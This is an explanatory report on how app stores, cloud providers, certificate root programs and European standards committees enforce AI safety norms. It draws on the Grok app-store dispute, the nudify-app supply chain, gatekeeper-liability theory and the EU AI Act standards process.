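# Private Standard-Setters and Platform Chokepoints as Enforcers of AI Safety Norms

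## What private standard-setters and chokepoints are

Governments write some of the rules for artificial intelligence, but private bodies enforce many of the rules that AI developers meet from day to day. Some of these bodies are private standard-setters, non-governmental organisations that write rules of conduct or technical requirements for others to follow. Others are gatekeepers, organisations that control a chokepoint. A chokepoint is a service that many developers or users must go through and that the gatekeeper can deny them, such as an app store, payment network or cloud service.

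Apple acted as a gatekeeper in January 2026, when it privately warned Elon Musk's company xAI that it would remove the Grok app from its store unless people stopped using the chatbot to make sexual images of real women and children. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that the warning became public only in April, through a letter from Apple to US senators. Some governments were still only investigating. The European Union, for example, opened its investigation of X, the social network that carries Grok, on 26 January.

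### Writing the rule, finding the breach, imposing a cost

Enforcement involves writing a rule, finding out who breaks it, and penalizing them. In public law, a legislature, an inspectorate and a court divide these jobs. A rule can do harm if no one detects or penalizes breaches. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a guide for lawmakers, warns that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight.

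Apple filled all three roles itself in the Grok case, which few private bodies can do. It wrote the App Store's guidelines, judged that both X and Grok had broken them, and could remove Grok from the store, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

| Private body | Rule it writes | How it finds a breach | Cost it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee | A technical standard | It does not look | None of its own |
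| Industry or professional association | A code for members | Mostly through complaints | Reprimand, expulsion |
| Auditor or certifier | Usually none; it applies another body's rule | Tests, documents, interviews | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| Insurer | Conditions of cover | Questions before cover, investigation after a claim | Higher price, exclusion, refusal |
| App store or model hub | Guidelines for what it will list | Review, user reports, outside investigations | Rejection, removal |
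| Payment network | Rules for merchants and their banks | Transaction monitoring, complaints | Fines, loss of card payments |
| Cloud provider | A usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do | Usage records, abuse reports | Suspension of service |

Detecting violations is often the weak point in enforcement, even for a company as rich as Apple. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple removed 19 apps that had concealed deepfake tools behind ordinary features, after an outside investigation exposed the network behind them. Apple already had the rule and the penalty, but it didn't know these apps were breaking the rule until investigators with no access to its records exposed them.

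### Membership, approval and access

The penalties in the table rest on different kinds of power. An association has power only over its members, so it cannot penalize a developer that never joined. Its heaviest penalty is expulsion, which takes away only the benefits of membership.

A third-party audit is an examination of a firm's claims or controls by an outside organisation. If the auditor withholds approval, the firm can still run its model and usually still sell it, so the refusal matters when a customer, lender or regulator insists on the auditor's approval. Similarly, a developer can ignore an insurer's refusal of cover unless a law or contract requires it to be insured. Curl and Rozenshtein class outside audits of AI developers as an emerging practice and compulsory insurance as a proposal, so there is still little demand for AI developers to have either.

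A platform controls access, so it can penalize a developer immediately by refusing it, without needing an outside party to insist on anything. That makes control over access the strongest kind of power on the list, and also the hardest to justify. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that platforms and model providers set rules that seem public in their effects, but that no identifiable political community has authored. For example, the public did not vote on Apple's guidelines, and a developer that dislikes them has few other ways onto an iPhone.

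A standards committee has none of these powers and depends on others to adopt its standards. The kinds of power can also combine. For example, a cloud provider could require its largest customers to undergo an audit, and the auditor could test them against a committee's standard. The standard would then be backed by a penalty, and the provider would not have to write its own.

### Which norms, and which of them anyone has measured

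"AI safety norms" is a loose term for many different expectations. Some concern harm to particular people, such as the norm against making sexual images of someone without consent. Others concern dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Still others concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and are expected to stay within the limits their operators set.

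Most of the measured enforcement concerns intimate images, largely because researchers can measure it from public app store listings. They can search the listings, count the results, and count again three months later. When a cloud provider closes an account over a suspicious question about pathogens, there is no public record for outsiders to count.

For the more serious harms, the literature mostly describes what tools exist. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, sorted into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari distinguishes this availability from strength, and found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Chokepoints can also lie outside the AI industry. Someone who has learned from a chatbot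 how to make a toxin still needs to buy the ingredients, so Curl and Rozenshtein count online marketplaces, and even sites for hiring casual workers, among the last gatekeepers before harm occurs. For AI agents, they cite legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's proposal that each agent carry a kind of licence plate, so that a marketplace could check its purchases more closely.

Findings about intimate images apply only partly to these cases. An app store that removes most of the offending apps reduces the harm, since each app has its own victims, but one supplier that fails to check may be enough for someone to make a biological weapon.

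### One product, from chip to user

Outsiders have traced the supply chain of nudify apps more fully than that of any other product. These apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examined 181 websites that offered such tools and together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

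**Computing power.** Every AI product depends on chips, and no other stage of production has fewer suppliers. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 per cent. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the leading factories use. But a chip maker cannot tell which buyers will train a medical model and which will generate fake nude images of strangers. Most developers rent their computing power from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These companies are better placed to enforce safety norms because they already meter each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off immediately.

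**The model.** A developer that runs its model on its own servers is a gatekeeper too, because it can refuse requests and close accounts. Nudify tools typically avoid this control because their makers start from open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, which anyone can download, run on a private machine and alter, including by removing the safeguards.

A **model hub** is a website where people publish, download and sometimes run AI models made by others. Users also share small add-ons there that teach a general image model to reproduce one person's face or body from a few photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that researchers have found nearly 35,000 such add-ons of real people since late 2022, most of them on public marketplaces of this kind. The hub's operator can delete an add-on, but not copies that users have already saved.

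**The app or website.** A maker who wants an app on phones needs approval from Apple or Google. In March 2026 the institute's researchers easily found nudify apps in both companies' stores with common search terms; by June the same searches no longer turned them up. A website doesn't need a store, but it needs a domain name and a network to deliver its pages. Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites and Vercel another 28, together roughly three-quarters of the sample. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found a similar concentration in an earlier count of 85 sites. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to serve 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. The institute stresses that nothing suggests the infrastructure companies know what they are supporting. It also doubts that one company acting alone would achieve much, because modern tools let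 a site's operator switch suppliers quickly. Leakage is the share of a blocked activity that continues by another route.

**Payment.** Card networks and payment processors have rules against this trade, but the sites work around them. The institute's scan detected Square on 39 sites and PayPal on 20, though a logo or a line of code does not prove a working account. When researchers traced payments on 28 of the sites, they found card payments running through cryptocurrency intermediaries, where banks may give them only limited scrutiny. CBS News reports that sites also send customers to pay through sham shops that claim to sell flowers or photography lessons. At least four of the 28 sites also took Telegram Stars, the messaging service's own currency. Users can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's stores, so both companies help process payments for nudification even though they ban nudify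 apps.

Search engines and social networks affect how easily users find these sites. The ten largest sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. A quarter of those visits came from unpaid search results and under 4 per cent from social media, so Google and Bing are more important chokepoints than YouTube or X. But search engines and social networks cannot block the more than half of visits that came from people who went straight to the address.

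Google operates at several points along this chain. It rents out computing power, develops models, runs an app store and a search engine, and supplies the sign-in button. A firm in that position could enforce a norm at several points at once, and it also earns money at several of them.

### Capture

Gatekeepers and standard-setters can use their power to benefit someone other than the people a rule should protect, which is usually called capture. Most accusations of capture are vague. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss tried to define it precisely. In their definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through that industry's intent and action. A single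 lenient decision or a regulator's honest mistake does not meet this definition.

"Public interest" is the difficult term. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. Private rules often have no statute behind them, so the nearest substitute is the interest of the people the rule claims to protect. By that measure, a private rule can instead favour the firms it regulates, the gatekeeper's own business, or a government.

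**Capture by the regulated firms** is the classic case. Industry groups have more money than the scattered public and more at stake in any single rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI makes the imbalance worse, because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than their overseers, and a few of them hold most of the resources. That argument is about lawmakers, but it applies at least as strongly to a standards committee that includes the companies' own engineers. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the result a democratic deficit, since many of the choices in an AI standard look technical but are about values. Public regulators can be captured too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that a central AI regulator would work well and proposes private regulatory bodies that compete with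 one another. Competition might keep them efficient, but developers could use their choice of regulator to pick a lenient one.

**Capture by the gatekeeper's own business** can happen without lobbying, because the enforcer and the interested party are the same company. The technology law professor Michael Veale told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators*, that app reviewers' "pay cheque depends on getting apps in the door", and he pointed to figures that give Apple's reviewers about 13 minutes per app. That average is weak evidence of how Apple handles contested apps such as Grok, which it sent back more than once. Revenue is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Apple and Google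 made $3.9 billion in revenue from nudify apps. Sherman is a campaigner, and the total includes Grok, a general chatbot that people also pay to use for other purposes, so it overstates the earnings from abuse by an unknown amount. Self-interest can also make a gatekeeper too strict with a rival's app.

**Capture by a government** occurs when officials use a private chokepoint for ends that the rule does not serve. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad authority to cut companies off from cloud computing could use it against firms the governing party dislikes, or as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Official pressure alone is not capture. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office as *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, three US senators urged the companies to remove X and Grok under the companies' own rules, for the sake of the women and children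 in the pictures. An official who pressed either company to drop a critic's app would be capturing its app store. To tell such pressure from capture, outsiders need to see what the official asked for and what the gatekeeper then did. The senators published their letter, but Apple's threat to xAI stayed private until April.

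## When a gatekeeper can enforce a rule, and when it will

Apple could threaten xAI because it controls access to the iPhone, and the threat mattered because xAI wanted to keep that access. Many gatekeepers lack that power over developers, and others have it but don't use it. Legal scholars studied both problems long before app stores existed, mostly in cases of financial fraud. Prosecutors struggled to deter fraudsters but could put pressure on the lawyers and accountants whose help the fraudsters needed.

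### Kraakman's four conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave this work its standard framework. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who won't sign off a company's books, for example, can stop a dishonest share sale even if no court ever convicts the seller. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions by which Kraakman judged whether the law should force a gatekeeper to act. In paraphrase:

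1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, since policing duties can spoil a gatekeeper's relations with honest customers.

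These conditions concern compulsion by the state, which most AI gatekeepers do not face. Kraakman saw weak private incentives as part of the case for a law. Without a law, a gatekeeper with weak incentives probably won't enforce the rule at all.

Reliability is the hardest condition to meet online. Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain writes that the defeat had no practical effect on how people spread or used such software. Newer file-sharing networks often had no central service to shut down. Openly downloadable AI models put gatekeepers in much the same position. Zittrain expected the injured parties to press software authors next to write programs that someone could recall or alter after installation.

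The cost of detection depends on how well the gatekeeper has to know its customers. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple signs, from chaperones, who monitor clients over a long, close relationship. He also described whistleblowers, who report what they find to the authorities. An app store that rejects any listing containing a banned search term is a bouncer. A cloud provider that tried to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project would have to be a chaperone, which would cost far more per customer.

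### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Kraakman assumed that a lawmaker could impose the duty. Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal dropped that assumption in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017). They treat regulation as a relationship among a regulator that writes the rule, a target whose conduct the rule should change, and an intermediary that works between them. Any of the three can be private. The intermediary supplies something the regulator lacks, such as staff on the ground, expertise, independence or legitimacy. One party can fill two roles, as Apple did when it wrote the rule and applied it to Grok. Intermediaries can also form chains, as when one body accredits the auditors who inspect a factory for another body.

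Capture can happen in more ways when there are three parties. A target can dominate the intermediary without influencing the regulator. An intermediary can press the regulator for rules that are cheap to check. Inspection firms, for example, prefer auditing documents to auditing in the field. And a regulator can appoint a docile intermediary to appear active. The risk depends heavily on who picks the intermediary and who pays it, because a target that hires its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. A follow-up article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, singles out the selection of intermediaries as a lesson for policy.

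### Two inequalities

Neither theory gives a sense of how large an incentive has to be, and simple arithmetic helps with that. Suppose a developer who cares only about money is deciding whether to break a gatekeeper's rule. Let *p* be the chance that the gatekeeper detects the breach and withdraws access, *V* the value of that access to the developer, and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. *L* is leakage, here the share of *V* that the developer could recover by another route. The developer complies when

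*p* × *V* × (1 − *L*) > *G*

Whether a developer obeys an app store's rule can depend on leakage, the share of its business it could keep by moving elsewhere. In an invented example, access to the store is worth $1,000,000 to a developer, breaking the rule would bring in $150,000, and the store has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. If the developer could keep 20 per cent of its business by moving to a website, its expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.3 × $1,000,000 × 0.8, or $240,000, so it complies. If it could keep 60 per cent, the expected loss falls to $120,000, so it breaks the rule. With these figures, breaking the rule becomes profitable once leakage exceeds 50 per cent.

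At 60 per cent leakage, the store could restore compliance by raising its chance of detection above 37.5 per cent. Below a 15 per cent chance of detection, though, this developer would break the rule even if it had nowhere else to go. A second gatekeeper can help, because two stores that each independently caught 30 per cent of breaches would together catch 51 per cent. But their checks may not be independent. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, argues that gatekeepers' powers to deter can depend on one another and that splitting the work among them leaves gaps.

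The gatekeeper has a calculation of its own. It acts when

*H* > *R* + *C* + *W*

where *H* is the legal and reputational loss it expects from doing nothing, *R* the revenue it gives up by acting, *C* the cost of review and *W* the cost of wrongful removals, including lawsuits and lost customers. If the gatekeeper takes a commission on sales, as app stores do, *R* rises along with *V*. The developers with the most to lose from removal are then also the most expensive to remove.

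Lawmakers and courts can change *H*, sometimes in the wrong direction. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases about messages that users had posted online. In 1991 a court did not hold the online service CompuServe liable because it believed, wrongly, that the company could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, to a publisher's stricter standard because it did screen users' messages. Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to screen. The Prodigy court described the choice as whether customers would pay enough extra for a filtered service to cover the cost of insuring against whatever the filters missed. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996.

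More recently, regulators have begun to require large firms to police the companies they deal with. *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must write inspection rights into their contracts and punish the violations they find. These duties raise *H*, though the article warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

Market power affects *H* too. *Intermediaries revisited*, a study of certification markets, argues that barriers to new rivals make an established certifier careful, because its reputation earns it money, but also let its checks slacken, because its customers have few alternatives. By the same reasoning, an app store with one serious competitor has a reputation to protect but little fear that users will leave over a scandal.

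The gatekeeper's choice affects the developer's. If *H* is small, the gatekeeper spends little on review, *p* falls, and developers who would have complied at a higher *p* do not.

### What the inequalities leave out

Some developers have motives other than money. A programmer who publishes an unrestricted model because they believe in open software gains something that no commission or fine offsets. And many firms follow rules without calculating *p*.

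Gatekeepers also punish some developers who comply, which harms those developers and weakens deterrence. If the store wrongly removed 10 per cent of compliant developers, the hypothetical developer with 20 per cent leakage would face an expected loss of $80,000 even when obeying the rule. The extra loss from breaking it would fall from $240,000 to $160,000, barely above the gain. If the store wrongly removed 15 per cent, the extra loss would be $120,000, and the developer would do better to break the rule.

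The inequalities also describe a single decision, while most developers and gatekeepers deal with each other for years. A firm that expects to need the store for a decade stands to lose ten years of income for one year's gain, while a firm that plans to close next month and reopen under another name stands to lose almost nothing. The gatekeeper also builds a reputation among developers for enforcing its rules each time it publicly removes one of them.

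Hardly anyone has measured *p*, *V* or *L* for AI, so the inequalities are better for finding the direction of an incentive than for predicting what a particular firm will do.

### Website certificates: the rule and the penalty

Private companies have enforced rules against one another for years in the market for website certificates, and have done much of it in public. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after verifying that the applicant controls the name. The browser then checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate, as Chromium's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* explains.

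A careless certificate authority endangers everyone, including websites that aren't its customers, because a forged certificate lets an attacker impersonate any site. The authority bears little of that harm, so it needs outside discipline.

The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers. Its members vote on changes to the Baseline Requirements, and a change needs support from both groups. The forum cannot punish anyone; penalties come from the companies that keep root stores, the lists of authorities their software trusts. If Google drops an authority from Chrome's list, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a full-page warning, which few businesses would accept.

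Google can add or remove certificate authorities without the forum's permission, and Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that it does so "at its sole discretion". Google also writes its own rules. In February 2025 it decided that a root certificate on Chrome's list could be used only to identify websites, not to sign software or email. Ristić reported in *Web PKI ditches TLS client authentication* that authorities were adapting well before the June 2026 deadline. One of them, Firmaprofesional, later disclosed on Mozilla's public bug tracker that seven of its certificates broke Chrome's policy. It accepted removal from Chrome's list without asking for an exemption.

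### Five authorities that lost Chrome's trust

**Symantec.** In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla newsgroup drew attention to suspicious certificates from Symantec, which sold certificates under brands including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Some of the suspicious certificates covered domains whose owners had not requested them (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). An investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations (Google, 2017, *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*).

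Google settled its plan in July, after long public debate, and withdrew trust in stages, with the last set for October 2018, 21 months after the newsgroup post. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than build a new system that browsers would trust. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision to withdraw trust as a consensus across browsers, so Symantec had no other large browser to turn to.

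Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, rather than any single disaster, as the reason for dropping the certificate authority Entrust. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reproduces a statement in which Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications". Even if he was right, Google was judging whether Entrust would be reliable in future. Chrome's cut-off for new Entrust certificates was 11 November 2024. Apple's followed on 15 November and Mozilla's on 30 November, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers.

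Google exempted existing Entrust certificates from its block, so website owners only had to buy their next certificate elsewhere. It also let companies override the block on their own machines. Both choices kept the burden on innocent third parties low.

Chrome stopped trusting new certificates issued after 31 July 2025 by two certificate authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, on nearly the same grounds. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) repeats the test in Chrome's policy that an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it.

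**eMudhra.** Enforcement was much faster in the most recent case. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that the Indian company eMudhra had created eight of its signing keys with so little randomness that anyone could work them out. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that an attacker could use those keys to forge a certificate for any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked the affected certificates on 17 October, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to the disclosure page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

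eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the global website-certificate business. The company said it had revoked the affected authorities within 14 hours, and that the business brought in only about 1 per cent of its revenue and no longer justified the compliance burden, as IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports. Its shares nevertheless fell 20 per cent, according to Malik (2026), in *eMudhra to exit SSL/TLS certification business following security vulnerability, shares plummet*. Investors apparently feared for the rest of a company that sells digital trust, so *V* has to include more than the income from the service at stake.

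Google then withdrew trust from eMudhra's last remaining root for certificates issued after 16 November. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) states that the company had not satisfactorily answered questions about how it handled its keys, which a firm has less reason to do once it has decided to leave.

These cases show that browser makers can remove an authority and survive the consequences. They are weaker evidence of deterrence. Five authorities lost Chrome's trust, even though those after Symantec had seen what happened to it, and nobody knows how many others behaved better out of fear. Entrust's six years of failures also suggest that an authority could break minor rules for a long time before browser makers punished it.

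### What AI has, and what it lacks

Public records did much of the detective work. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack a log's signed timestamp. The logs also limited the damage in the eMudhra case. They held no certificates issued with the weak keys since April 2025, when eMudhra created them, so browsers that require logging could not have been attacked. (Much other software doesn't check the logs, and some of it will go on trusting the bad keys until someone updates it.)

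Authorities are also expected to publish reports on their own failures. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's commentary, says that incident reports and monitoring provide "what little visibility exists" into how authorities operate.

Some AI records are public, such as app store listings, but there is no public log of training runs. A public log of what people ask chatbots would be a serious invasion of privacy, so the certificate system would not work for AI without changes. Incident reports would be easier to copy.

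Certificate rules are also easy to check. To prove that the eMudhra keys were compromised, the researcher signed a short message with each of them, and anyone with free software could confirm the signatures. There is no comparable proof that a model gives meaningful help to someone building a weapon, because the result depends on which test the evaluator runs, how hard they push the model and what they count as help. A ban on nudify apps is closer to a certificate rule, because an investigator can upload a test image and look at the result, provided they find the hidden feature. Even with certificates, the rule determines only whether a breach occurred, and Google used its own judgement to decide when Entrust had committed too many.

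AI most resembles the web's certificate system in how concentrated its gatekeepers are. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla run the most important root stores, and a certificate authority they all reject has no other way to reach most web users. Chip makers, cloud providers and the two main phone app stores have similar positions, but they lose this control over open models that people have already downloaded.

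Browser makers also give up very little when they remove a certificate authority. They earn no commission on certificates, so *R* is close to zero, although Google runs its own certificate authority and could gain from a rival's removal. App stores and cloud providers, by contrast, earn money directly from the developers they would have to cut off. Customers of a removed certificate authority can also get an equivalent certificate from another one, usually within days, while a business built on a particular AI model may find no equivalent.

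## Standards bodies: how AI rules are written and who writes them

The CA/Browser Forum's rules matter because browser makers punish certificate authorities that break them, while Europe's technical standards for AI get their force from the EU's AI Act. The Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to manage risk, use suitable data and allow human oversight. Lawmakers left private standards bodies to specify details such as how representative a dataset has to be and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

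### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests and, if satisfied with the result, cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law. The first one for the AI Act, EN 18286, took almost three and a half years.

On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on AI. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and its working groups drafted the standards.

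Experts apply to join JTC 21 through a national standards body. In the working groups, they speak for themselves and their employers. Only the national delegations vote, and each presents positions that a "mirror committee" has agreed in its home country. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft.

CEN and CENELEC open a completed draft to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through a national body. The national members then normally hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July.

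The European Commission then checks whether the text meets the Act's requirements. It uses its own staff for the AI standards, although for earlier laws it often hired consultants from the accounting firm EY, which also has people on JTC 21. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described the checklist its reviewers follow. Among other things, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had tried the checklist on every AI draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

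The Official Journal cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers only the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires, meaning a provider's documented procedures for developing, checking and maintaining its AI systems. A provider that follows it must still show by other means that it meets the Act's other rules, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

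### Why a voluntary standard works almost like a law

EN 18286 is voluntary, but the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the company broke the law. A company that uses its own method instead has to justify it. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the only external text used to assess the system before it goes on sale.

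In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for crushed stone because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The dispute was over stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The court also said that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits wanted free access to harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, that standards bodies normally sell. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose standards once it has cited them. Companies can still buy EN 18286 as a PDF from commercial catalogues such as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

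These rulings make it hard for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for a standard. It had nevertheless told campaigners that it "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce or for how they produce it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, called this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission replied that it monitors the process and can refuse a standard, but has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the text complies with the law.

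EU institutions have several ways to stop a bad standard. The Commission can decline to cite it, and may write its own "common specifications" if it finds the committee's work deficient. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. All of these are ways to reject or replace a finished text, so they give the public little influence over the choices the committee makes while drafting.

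The JTC 21 standards also leave out much of what people mean by AI safety. They concern high-risk uses, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. That code is voluntary too, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for its report *Bias baked in*. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people identified in other members' posts, and checked a few other online sources. It found 143 people.

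| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. The largest foreign companies had more. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon.

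The list is incomplete, as the group acknowledges. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the group could not confirm everyone's membership. There is also an obvious bias in who reports their membership online, although the group saw no reason to expect one. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from it. If the committee had exactly 200 members and the group classified its 143 correctly, corporations and consultancies would hold between 39 and 68 per cent of the seats, depending on who the other 57 were.

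According to the Commission, however, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The results are on a platform that only participants and some officials can open, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or who counted as independent. Only two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

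The two counts may be closer than they look. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample counted as independent, and the 29 unclassified people were also outside industry, 62 per cent of the sample would be non-corporate. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how consultants are classified, and they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Some work for themselves, while others, according to the group's sources, take seats on behalf of large companies in countries where those companies have no office.

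National committees matter more for the final decision because national delegations cast the votes. The few committees that publish their membership have a similar makeup to the campaigners' sample. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee and more than half of those on the French one. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed nationally.

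EU law tries to offset this by guaranteeing that groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests have access to the standards process. The Commission pays them grants for standards work in all fields, not only AI. These average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The groups can take part in drafting but cannot vote. They do hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

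### The advantage of arriving early

Counting seats can understate the influence of well-prepared members. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that international standard-setting is a political contest, even though participants discuss it in technical language. Those who hear of a proposal early and can agree on a common position tend to win. Once a committee has a draft, latecomers have to argue against work already done. Companies whose preferred design loses may have to pay to change their products.

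Drafting at JTC 21 often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. A company that already has an internal AI policy can submit it straight away, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

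Companies can gain a head start in shaping European AI standards by working on global ones. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give priority to standards from the global bodies ISO and IEC where these meet European needs. More than a third of the standards that their joint AI committee, JTC 21, was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Campaigners could identify the editors of seven of those texts, and six worked for companies. Consumer and trade union groups have guaranteed access to the European process but no automatic right to take part at the global level.

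Büthe and Mattli found that European firms had an advantage over American ones at ISO and IEC. Each European country had one main standards body, which could pass information to its firms and bring their views together, while the United States had many, which often competed. At JTC 21, a multinational can use the European structure to its advantage by joining the national body in each country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

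### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the company, not the model

The best-known global standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Certification firms sell audits that check whether an organisation meets these requirements.

A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place. The auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its chatbot for dangerous answers, that staff follow it and that managers read the results, all without asking the chatbot a question. The standard sets no limit on how often the chatbot may fail, so a certified company could sell a chatbot that fails more often than an uncertified competitor's.

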